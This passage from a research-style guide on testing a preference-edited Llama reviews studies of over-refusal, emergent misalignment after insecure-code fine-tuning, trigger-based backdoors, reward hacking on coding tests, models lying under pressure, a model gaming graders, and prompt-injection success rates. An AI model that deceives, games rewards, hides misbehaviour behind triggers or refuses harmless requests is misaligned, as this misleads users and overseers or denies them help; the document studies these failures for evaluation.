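A group can also have cyclic preferences, even when each member is consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the classic example of three people ranking three answers. One ranks them 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 3, 1, 2. Two of the three people prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. A model trained to match their votes would learn this cycle, and no consistent revision of its preferences could keep all three.

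A small sample of voters can produce cyclic majorities even when the population's preferences have no cycles. If 60% of the simulated population prefers one outcome, six random voters, the number used in the assembly edit, will produce a majority for the other about 18% of the time and a tie about 28% of the time. Counting cycles in the votes before training would show whether this has happened. If the edit's training pairs were a random sample, roughly 27,000 sets of three outcomes, drawn from its 373, would have votes on all three pairs, which is plenty for the count. Where the votes are cyclic, the team can fit a ranking to them and train on that, as long as it reports which majorities the ranking overrode.

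### Were the preferences consistent before the edit?

All of this assumes that a model has preferences that an edit could disturb. One objection is that its choices depend so much on wording and option order that any inconsistency after an edit was probably there already.

There is good evidence that language models rank their preferences stably. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, typing errors, rephrased questions and different option labels. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, utility models fitted to seven newer models predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and the choices passed transitivity checks. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) studied choices of flights, restaurants and products in nine open models. The results held up when the prompt and option order changed,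 and they depended more on the model than on how the question was asked.

Models look less coherent under stricter tests. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and made seven versions of each, with the original in the middle and each version having more of whatever makes the outcome attractive than the one before. They had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. The models met this standard in 59.5% of cases on average, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met it in 60.0%. Yet when the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

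The two results are compatible, because a single dip in the seven steps counts as a failure, while fitting a utility model smooths out such dips. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved. So models seem to have a rough order of preference, but a team shouldn't expect every choice to follow it.

Moral choices look less stable. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, covering seven moral principles in 12 sets of questions. A single ranking of the principles fitted the model's choices in 36 of the 60 sets, compared with about one set in 400 for random choices. But swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm first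 with the options in one order and second from last when they were swapped.

The best reply to the objection is to compare the edited model with the original, because the edit is responsible only for inconsistency that the original lacks. If 6% of triads are cyclic in both the original Llama and the edited one, the edit hasn't made the preferences less consistent.

Averaging over wordings also helps, since a single prompt can mislead. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that the original wording of a moral dilemma understated the difference between reasoning and other models by a factor of about ten, and recommends routinely testing several prompts. But averages can hide disagreement. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models gave a tidy ranking, with physical harm at the top, that matched none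 of their individual sets.

Averaging consistent rankings can also create cycles, just as voting can. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and answers from one or another. They gave seven open models choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. In nearly all cases, noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies, even when the wording and order were fixed. Their test assumes that all outcomes are equally noisy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own spread, so it is somewhat harsh on the utility models used in this field. Unequal spreads could explain some of the cases where a single ranking fell short, but never a cycle among majority choices. Chawla and colleagues' own fits also put essentially all the weight on one ranking in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

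If they are right, an edit might change how often a model uses each ranking without changing the rankings themselves. To check for this, a team should count cycles separately for each wording and order before averaging. If cycles rise within a single wording, the trained preference conflicts with neighbouring ones. If they rise only in the average, the edited model probably ranks options consistently within each wording but differently across wordings, and the team should find out which wordings its users will see.

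## Checking refusals and broad misconduct

After an edit, a model can keep its other values and rank outcomes consistently, yet start helping people do harm or refusing people who mean no harm. An edit can also make a model misbehave without being asked to, which is a separate fault and needs its own tests.

### Two refusal rates

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, declining both "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Kim and Kim (2026) use this example in *Refuse without Refusal*, where they split the answers used in safety training into a stock refusal phrase and a reason for refusing. The stock phrases made models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because the models came to rely on superficial cues. A refusal may therefore depend on the wording of a request as well as on what the person wants, and an edit unrelated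 to safety can change how a model responds to wording.

A team needs to measure the share of harmful requests that the model declines and also the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless ones that it declines. Either rate alone is easy to misread, since a model that declines everything scores perfectly on harmful requests. An edit that makes a model readier to refuse raises both rates, and one that makes it readier to comply lowers both. An edit can also blur the difference between the two kinds of request, so that the model declines fewer harmful ones and more harmless ones. A formula from signal detection theory helps to tell these cases apart:

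$$d=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

H is the share of harmful requests the model declines, F is the share of harmless requests it declines, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If the model's inclination to refuse follows bell curves of equal width for the two kinds of request, d stays the same when only its general readiness to refuse changes, and falls when the model gets worse at telling the two kinds apart. The numbers below are invented.

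| Model | Harmful requests declined | Harmless requests declined | d | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95% | 3% | 3.5 | 4% |
| Readier to refuse | 99% | 10% | 3.6 | 5.5% |
| Readier to comply | 85% | 1% | 3.4 | 8% |
| Worse at telling them apart | 90% | 8% | 2.7 | 9% |

The last column averages the rate at which the model answers harmful requests and the rate at which it declines harmless ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a summary score of this kind next to the separate rates. The average is nearly the same for the bottom two models, although one has become too permissive and the other confused, so a team should report both rates.

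Both rates could plausibly fall after the citizen assembly edit, because each of its 10,196 training questions calls for an "A" or a "B", so the training rewards answering and never shows a refusal. The edit's safeguard penalised changes in the model's activations on general instructions, which protects refusals only to the extent that those instructions resemble harmful requests.

Training on harmless data can weaken refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat became less safe in every case tested after training on ordinary, useful data. Safety declined more in some categories of harm than in others, and the pattern was similar for both models and all the harmless datasets. An overall score can therefore hide a large loss in one category, such as fraud or election interference. Kaplan's control, trained only on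 correct medical advice, also refused less often.

### Testing and counting refusals

*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 2,000 school maths problems and then gave it 420 harmful requests and 350 harmless ones, a two-sided test that a small team could copy. The harmful requests came from XSTest, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones from XSTest and JailbreakBench. The paper repeated the training five times, each with a new random seed and a new sample of the maths problems.

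With one answer per request and 80% power, a test of this size can detect a fall in the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to about 90%, or a rise in the refusal rate on harmless requests from 3% to about 8%. It would usually miss the rise from 3% to 5% that mattered to the invented government department. Detecting that rise takes about 1,500 answers from each model.

Asking the same questions again is a poor way to make up the difference. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of the time when given harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, for example through role-play. If those refusals were spread evenly over the prompts, the model would refuse about one prompt in a thousand on all four of its attempts. It refused about 9% of them all four times,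 so a small group of prompts accounts for roughly half of the refusals. A team should look at which prompts those are and whether the edit has added new ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a broader sample, with 962 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests on ten sensitive subjects, and 214 from XSTest.

Refusals are hard to count, particularly after fine-tuning. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I can't" or "I apologize". The maths study avoided this method because it misses some refusals by fine-tuned models, and how many it misses depends on the model's style. An edited model that refuses in new words would seem to refuse less often than it does. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers instead, partly because it comes from a different model family than the one they tested.

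An answer can also be safe without being a refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares a phrase-based refusal test with a harm classifier on 91,090 answers to harmful requests. The two disagreed on 9,653 answers, more than one in ten. In one group of fine-tuned models, 535 of 1,800 answers contained neither a refusal nor anything classified as harmful. A model trained on one-letter answers could easily produce more of these, for example by replying "B" to a request for malware. A phrase list would count that reply as compliance, and a harm classifier would count it as safe. The team should therefore sort answers into those that decline, those that help, those that avoid the request without saying so, and those that make no sense.

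### Training models on human values

In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured safety after edits that were more like the assembly's than training on maths problems is. They trained versions of Llama-2 7B, an older open model, to hold 154 different profiles of the ten basic human values described by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include power, hedonism, security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Fourteen profiles were extreme, rating one value or one group of related values as important and the rest as unimportant. The other 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey. Choi and colleagues picked the ten respondents closest to each extreme profile, so the real profiles are less varied and more lopsided than a random sample of Europeans would be.

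In training, each model first learned to write arguments that fit its profile, then to state how far it agreed with statements about values. On a standard values questionnaire, the trained models matched their target profiles more closely than a model that had the profile only in its prompt.

Choi and colleagues then gave the models 3,000 sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text, and 17,700 that mention groups people often look down on. Lower figures are better in both columns.

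| Training | Toxicity probability | Negative statements about groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profile in the prompt only | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Value profile through training (average of 154) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

The toxicity result is the stronger of the two. Value training nearly doubled the toxicity rate, while no other kind of training raised it by even a point. Toxic training text doesn't explain this, because only 5 of more than 8,000 training samples scored above 50% on a toxicity classifier and none above 70%. Negative statements about groups, shown in the second column, became more common after every kind of training, and training on dialogue summarisation increased them more than value training did.

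Choi and colleagues also looked for links between values and particular harms in the models' answers to 1,030 harmful instructions. Hedonism was linked to more harmful answers about sexual content and physical harm. Power was linked to more hate speech but less deception and less violence. Universalism, which sounds benign, was linked to more harmful answers about deception and political campaigning. When Choi and colleagues told the value-trained models to disregard universalism, the models' average harm score on deception fell from 3.43 to 2.69, compared with 2.91 under a plain safety instruction.

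These links are useful leads, but they come from 250 comparisons between ten values and 25 categories of harm, and about a dozen of those would look significant at the 5% level by chance. Choi and colleagues relate the strongest links to findings in psychology, but a link in either direction can often be explained plausibly.

The study also gives little evidence about refusals. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions scored up to 5 for the most harmful answer, the untrained Llama averaged between 3.51 and 4.31 in the three categories that Choi and colleagues examined most closely, so it probably refused very little to begin with. The value-trained models scored slightly lower in all three. All four test sets try to draw out harmful text, so none could show over-refusal. The results suggest that an edit toward the values of real people can make a model's language nastier, which a refusal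 test wouldn't detect, but they don't show how many refusals such an edit would remove from a modern assistant. In the newer models that Arora and colleagues trained, some benign values, including empathy, raised the refusal rate and others, such as creativity, lowered it.

### The insecure-code experiment

In the best-known case of broad misalignment, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, *Nature*, 2026). In each task, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out tasks, while the original model rarely did so.

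Betley and colleagues next asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a separate copy of GPT-4o to rate each answer for harm and coherence, and discarded the incoherent ones. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time. Its misaligned answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and advice to a user fed up with a husband to consider hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

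In the experiment's controls, training on secure code didn't produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's perceived intent drives the effect, which is consistent with the persona account.

Another control separates broad misalignment from weakened refusals. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned some models to stop refusing harmful requests. These models complied with these requests but didn't show the same misconduct on innocent questions. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, but they gave harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it. A team that tested the insecure-code model only on refusals might well have missed this behavior.

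Betley and colleagues also found that the format of a question can hide misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 15,000 number sequences written by a model they had told to be evil, and left that instruction out of the training data. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same structure as the training examples. Asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in all of them, including some that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. They also trained a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word.

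Someone testing the edited Llama should therefore ask some of the misconduct questions in the A-or-B format used for the edit, as well as asking ordinary conversational ones. This is more important after some repairs. According to the review of earlier work in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), mixing ordinary data with the harmful data, or following it with harmless training, can hide broad misalignment from general tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the training data.

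### Cheating on coding rewards

Reinforcement learning, like fine-tuning on bad examples, can lead to broad misalignment. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If the reward has a loophole, the model may learn to collect it without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an environment built to produce this, with 103 coding problems whose automatic tests are deliberately wrong, so a correct solution fails them. A model can earn the reward by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the answers the tests expect. The researchers train other models on a version without these loopholes to separate the effect of cheating from that of practising code.

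In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding rewards began to misbehave in other settings. Safety training on chat-style prompts then repaired their answers in conversation, but the models still misbehaved when working as agents.

The pattern makes sense if safety training works best in situations like those it covers. For a preference edit, it means that good results on chat questions are weak evidence of how the model will behave when it runs software or handles a budget. If the department plans to use the edited Llama as an agent, the test should include multi-step tasks that offer a chance to cheat, and the team should count how often the original and edited models each do so. These tasks matter less for a model that will only answer questions, though people often turn chat models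 into agents later without testing them again.

### What a single rate hides

Most studies of broad misalignment ask a model a few open questions and report one number, the share of answers that a judge considers misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, replaced that number with a benchmark called EMERGE, which scores eight behaviours separately: abusive language, hostility to humans, dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (stating false things as fact), sycophancy, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Each behaviour has roughly 400 test items and its own grading instructions.

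One study fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause broad misalignment, producing 104 models. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained benign counterparts on the same prompts, with good answers in place of the bad ones. It left out test items on the subject of a model's training data, so requests for malware didn't count against a model trained on insecure code. Where refusing was the right response, as with dangerous content, a refusal counted as good behaviour. In tests of deception or sycophancy, a refusal gave the judges nothing to compare with the correct answer, so the study excluded refusals and reported the change in them separately.

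For each behaviour, they compare the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

Δ divides the increase in a model's failure rate by how much that rate could still have risen. On the deception items, Gemma-4-31B already failed about 70% of the time before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on the 13 datasets raised this by an average of 12 points. Because the rate could have risen by only about 30 points, Δ is 0.43. The same 12-point increase would give a Δ of only 0.12 for a model that started at zero, so a large Δ can accompany a modest change in what users see. Domingues and colleagues also publish the raw differences, and a team should look at both.

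The table shows some of their results, averaged over the datasets. Columns two to five show Δ, and the last column shows the raw change in the refusal rate.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | Sycophancy | Refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.438 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.127 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.223 | −2.8 |
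| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.116 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.005 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.011 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have similar averages, but only the Qwen model became noticeably more sycophantic. The two Gemma-3 models refused more often after harmful training but also became much more deceptive. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that refusal rates and misconduct can change separately.

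Domingues and colleagues also scored all 104 fine-tuned models on the eight open questions that Betley and colleagues used. The single rate from these questions was a fairly good measure of how much a model had changed overall, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a much worse measure of what had changed. Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Models trained on wrong maths answers also averaged 0.00, but their deception score rose by 0.31. A rate of zero on a short list of questions is therefore weak evidence that an edit caused no misconduct.

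The benign twins did about as well as the original models. Their average Δ was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning as such caused the damage. The clear exception was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, with a Δ of 0.275. The secure-code data shares few prompts with the insecure code, so it isn't a true twin, and fine-tuning on code in general may explain part of that model's result.

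Some of the apparent misconduct may be lost ability, because a model that can no longer recall a fact can appear to lie about it. To check this, Domingues and colleagues tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B each lost about 6 points, which makes Ministral's place at the top of the ranking a little doubtful. Across all the models, though, lost ability correlated only weakly with deception (−0.16) and almost not at all with sycophancy (−0.07).

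The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due to the training method rather than robustness. Domingues and colleagues used a common technique that adds small trainable adapters to parts of a model. Because of this model's unusual design, the adapters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. An edit that reaches more of its weights might have a larger effect.

Each combination of model and dataset had a single training run, and one person checked the judges' work. The benchmark is still a better starting point than the eight questions. A team with less time could test only the behaviours that matter most for its model, as long as it still compares the edited model with the original and the benign twin.

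### Low rates and unstable ones

The rate of broad misalignment depends heavily on the model. In *The devil in the details* (2025), Dickson reports that open models gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% before. The rate rose about tenfold but was still about one-thirtieth of the 20% that Betley and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Detecting the difference between 0.07% and 0.68% with 80% power takes about 1,600 independent answers from each model, which the usual eight questions can't provide.

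Betley and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in more capable models, which might explain the low rates in small open models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between the effect and model size in the models they tested, and the two newest models changed least. The Qwen result may come from the training method, so it is too early to say that newer models are less affected.

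The measured rate of misalignment depends on how the answers are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of model answers repeatedly with different judges and slightly different cut-off rules. The share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, a spread about 15 times as wide as the gap Dickson measured. Published rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a team should score the original, the edited model and the control with the same judge on the same day.

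The kind of data matters as well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from harmful human-written documents reliably caused broad misalignment in more than one model, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. A synthetic question followed by an assistant's answer may be the most direct way to teach a model what kind of assistant it is. The assembly data also consists of synthetic questions and answers, although a one-letter answer reveals less about character than a paragraph of advice does. Li and colleagues found that changing only the format of harmful data roughly halved the effect, which is consistent with this.

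### Edits made with good intentions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from deliberately harmful data. The assembly's votes on taxes, crime and foreign aid are ordinary opinions, and the benign twins suggest that ordinary content rarely causes broad misconduct, though harmless content can cause it.

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the edited model in the running example, on harmless data about unpopular tastes in art, music and books. Afterwards, 5.88% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This is probably the most relevant warning for a preference edit, because the data is about preferences and seems safe. The main qualification comes from *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which found that training on unpopular tastes caused broad misalignment but training on popular ones didn't. This may be because a stated love of obscure and disliked art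 suggests an odd or contrarian character, which a love of popular art doesn't.

If this is right, editing a model toward the majority views of a citizen assembly should be fairly safe, because those views are by definition common. Editing it toward the views of a small or extreme group would be riskier, even if each view is harmless. Choi and colleagues' profiles lean toward extremes, which may be part of why their models became more toxic.

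The side effects may also depend on whether the model already holds the views it is trained on. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. Any preference edit trains a model against some of its own choices. In the assembly edit these were fewer than half, since the original Llama already agreed with the majority on 73.2% of the test questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether the result for beliefs carries over to preferences.

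Well-chosen values can also make a model safer. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) fine-tuned models to stay faithful to a persona while respecting the values of global citizenship. This lowered their harmfulness score by 0.152 to 0.371, depending on the model, compared with answers given under the harmful persona. However, answers that ignored the persona were safer still. The same edit can therefore look like an improvement or a loss depending on the baseline, and the assembly edit should be compared with the original Llama.

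A fair expectation for a well-meant edit is some loss of refusals, because harmless training has caused it in several studies, and little or no broad misconduct. The second expectation is less certain, since hardly anyone has looked for misconduct after an edit of political preferences. For the edited Llama, a reasonable test would include:

- Several hundred harmful requests and at least as many harmless ones that resemble them, with results for each category. Requests about election interference, targeted propaganda and hatred of political groups deserve their own category, because they are closest to the training data.
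- The eight EMERGE behaviours, or at least deception, sycophancy and discrimination, where the single rate is least informative.
- A set of the same misconduct questions as forced choices between A and B, with the order of the options varied.
- A few agentic tasks that the model can complete either honestly or by cheating, if anyone might use it as an agent.
- The same tests on a control trained on neutral questions. A reasoning model also needs them with reasoning on and off, since reasoning can hide drift.

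The team should also read a sample of the answers that the judges marked as safe. A judge that checks for violence or slurs can easily miss the harm in an answer that politely advises a citizen not to bother voting.

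## Checking honesty, including what the model says about its own views

A model can refuse the right requests and behave decently but still mislead the people who use it. Honesty needs three tests, because a model can pass one and fail another. The first checks whether the model says what it believes when someone gives it a reason not to. The second checks whether it reports its own work accurately, including the failures. The third checks whether what it says about itself matches its choices.

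### Statements under pressure

A test of factual knowledge can't detect lying, because a wrong answer may come from ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares what a model states under pressure with its belief, defined as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. A statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie if the situation implies that someone will take the statement as true.

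Each of the 1,500 examples starts from a checkable proposition, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A person wrote a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. An invented example would be a request for a speech in which an official boasts that poverty has nearly vanished. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Another model extracts the value stated in each reply, and a program compares the values.

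*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six forms of pressure, which include pushing a model to repeat a falsehood it has already told, to continue a draft that contains one, and to invent statistics. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also questioned GPT-4o after its answers, in a way meant to take it out of the role it had been playing. Its account of whether it had lied matched the automated verdict in 83.6% of cases.

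GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the method is more useful today than the rates.

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so it can rise after an edit even if the model gives fewer honest answers. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief. In an invented example, an unedited model answers 45 of 100 questions honestly, lies on 40, and evades or has no consistent belief on 15. After an edit, it answers 30 honestly, lies on 30, and evades or has no consistent belief on 40. Its score rises from 60% to 70%. A team should therefore report all three shares. Doing so matters for an 8-billion-parameter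 Llama, since Ren and colleagues found that smaller models pass the checks for consistent belief less often.

MASK also can't detect an edit that changes the model's beliefs. If training toward the assembly's views led Llama to overstate how many jobs a carbon tax would destroy in both neutral and pressured answers, MASK would score it as honest. The team can find such changes by comparing the original and edited models' neutral answers with the facts, and it should write extra questions on the policies in the training data. MASK excludes matters of opinion by design, so it also doesn't test whether a model misstates its political leanings.

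Ren and colleagues also found a link between honesty and preferences. They used the procedure from *Utility Engineering* to fit utilities for a broad set of outcomes plus 20 new ones, half of them honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and half dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. For each model they computed the gap between the two averages:

$$\Delta U=\bar U(\text{honest acts})-\bar U(\text{dishonest acts})$$

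Models with a larger gap lied less often on MASK. The correlation was about −0.52 across all examples and stronger after excluding those where the model had no consistent belief. It comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that changing a model's utilities would change how often it lies. Still, the 20 outcomes are easy to add to a preference test, and if the gap shrinks after an edit, that is a good reason to run the full benchmark.

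### Honesty after training on risky financial advice

Narrow training can lower a model's MASK score. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, a dataset known to cause broad misalignment. Its MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, although the benchmark is unrelated to investment advice.

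If the test used the 1,000 public questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way, so the fall is probably real. Fine-tuning in general may explain part of it, because the experiment had no control model trained on sound financial advice. The original model's score is also listed as 53.6% in another experiment. The discrepancy may be a difference between runs or a typo, and readers can't tell which.

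Herbster and colleagues then raised the score by steering. To find a direction for honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each one under two prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They fitted a simple classifier to the activations from the honest and dishonest answers, which gave them the direction v and a boundary m between the two groups.

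For each token, let ρ be the position of the activations h along v. Tokens at or above the boundary stay as they are. For a token below it, the researchers tried two corrections:

$$h' = h+(s-\rho)\,v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,v$$

The formula on the left moves the token to a fixed target s, a typical position for honest answers. The formula on the right reflects it across the boundary, giving a full mirror image when α is 1. In an invented example with the boundary at 2, the target at 5 and α at 1, a token at 1 moves to 5 under the target method and to 3 under the mirror method. A token at 3 doesn't move under either method.

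| Llama-3.3-70B, MASK honesty score | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| After risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

With steering, the two models score nearly the same, and both score far above the unsteered original. Steering therefore did more than undo the damage, though its effect would presumably end once steering stopped. The steering direction came from the original model and also worked on the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had left it largely intact. This is useful for a team that trusts its original model but doubts the edited version.

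On Llama, steering toward honesty with the target method raised the honesty score but lowered results on general benchmarks, because many activations for neutral text lie near or below the boundary and the method moves them too. The mirror method moves these activations only slightly and preserved ability best. A MASK score can also rise because a model evades more questions, so the steered models' shares of honest and evasive answers would be more informative than their total scores.

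### Reporting its own work

Honest answers about poverty statistics are weak evidence that a model will admit it skipped a test. Training with a commercial purpose can affect a model's honesty about its own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the previous version, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

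The removal lowered performance on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. At maximum effort, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At high effort, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 falling for scammers more easily and negotiating worse deals. Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning conduct that earlier models had shown in the simulation.

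Anthropic also ran a set of honesty tests on both models.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of coding work that leave out an important failure | roughly 15% | 3.7% |
| Wrong answers after a careless reading of misleading code | 25% | 0% |
| Reporting figures from visibly flawed data | above 0% | 0% |
| Confident answers about a command-line tool the model has never seen | more than ten times as many as Opus 4.8 | close to none |
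| MASK, public questions | lower score | higher score |
| Admitting to being an AI when told to play a human | similar | 97% |

The 15% is inferred from the launch announcement, where Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is around four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass unremarked. In the test behind the first row, the model sees a record of a coding session that partly failed, perhaps because some tests don't pass or a requested feature is missing. A user then asks for a summary, sometimes adding that the work looks great, without asking whether anything went wrong. Any team could copy this design, but it is limited because the model didn't do the work it describes and the sessions are shorter than most in which users encounter the problem.

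These results don't isolate the effect of the removed training, because the two models also differ in other ways, including general ability. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the effect or compare copies of one model trained with and without the component. The gains on careless reading may come from greater skill as much as from greater honesty. Anthropic also found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. In some of these, it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic found no sign that this made the finished model's conduct worse.

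Opus 4.8 is weaker than Opus 4.7 at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, a single attack in coding tasks succeeded 7.03% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.34% on Opus 4.7. When the models operated a computer's screen, the rates were 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and 0.46% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 did better in a browser test, but the testers had designed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

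Anthropic gives no cause for the weaker resistance to prompt injection. It links the removal of training against adversarial agents only to the results with scammers in the business simulation. It also reports that Opus 4.8 less often mistakes harmless content for an attack, so the resistance may be weaker partly because the model is less suspicious in general.

### Training on an audience's approval

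The Opus case doesn't show exactly what the model learned from its business training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) show more directly how rewarding success with an audience can increase deception. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the model used in the assembly edit) to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

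For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of twenty people with different personas, who each gave their thoughts and chose one version. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version most of the audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items for each task. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

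| Problem | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 2.28% → 2.60% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.08% → 6.41% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 23.02% → 24.97% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 7.78% → 5.53% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 0.98% → 1.37% | 1.60% → 1.86% |

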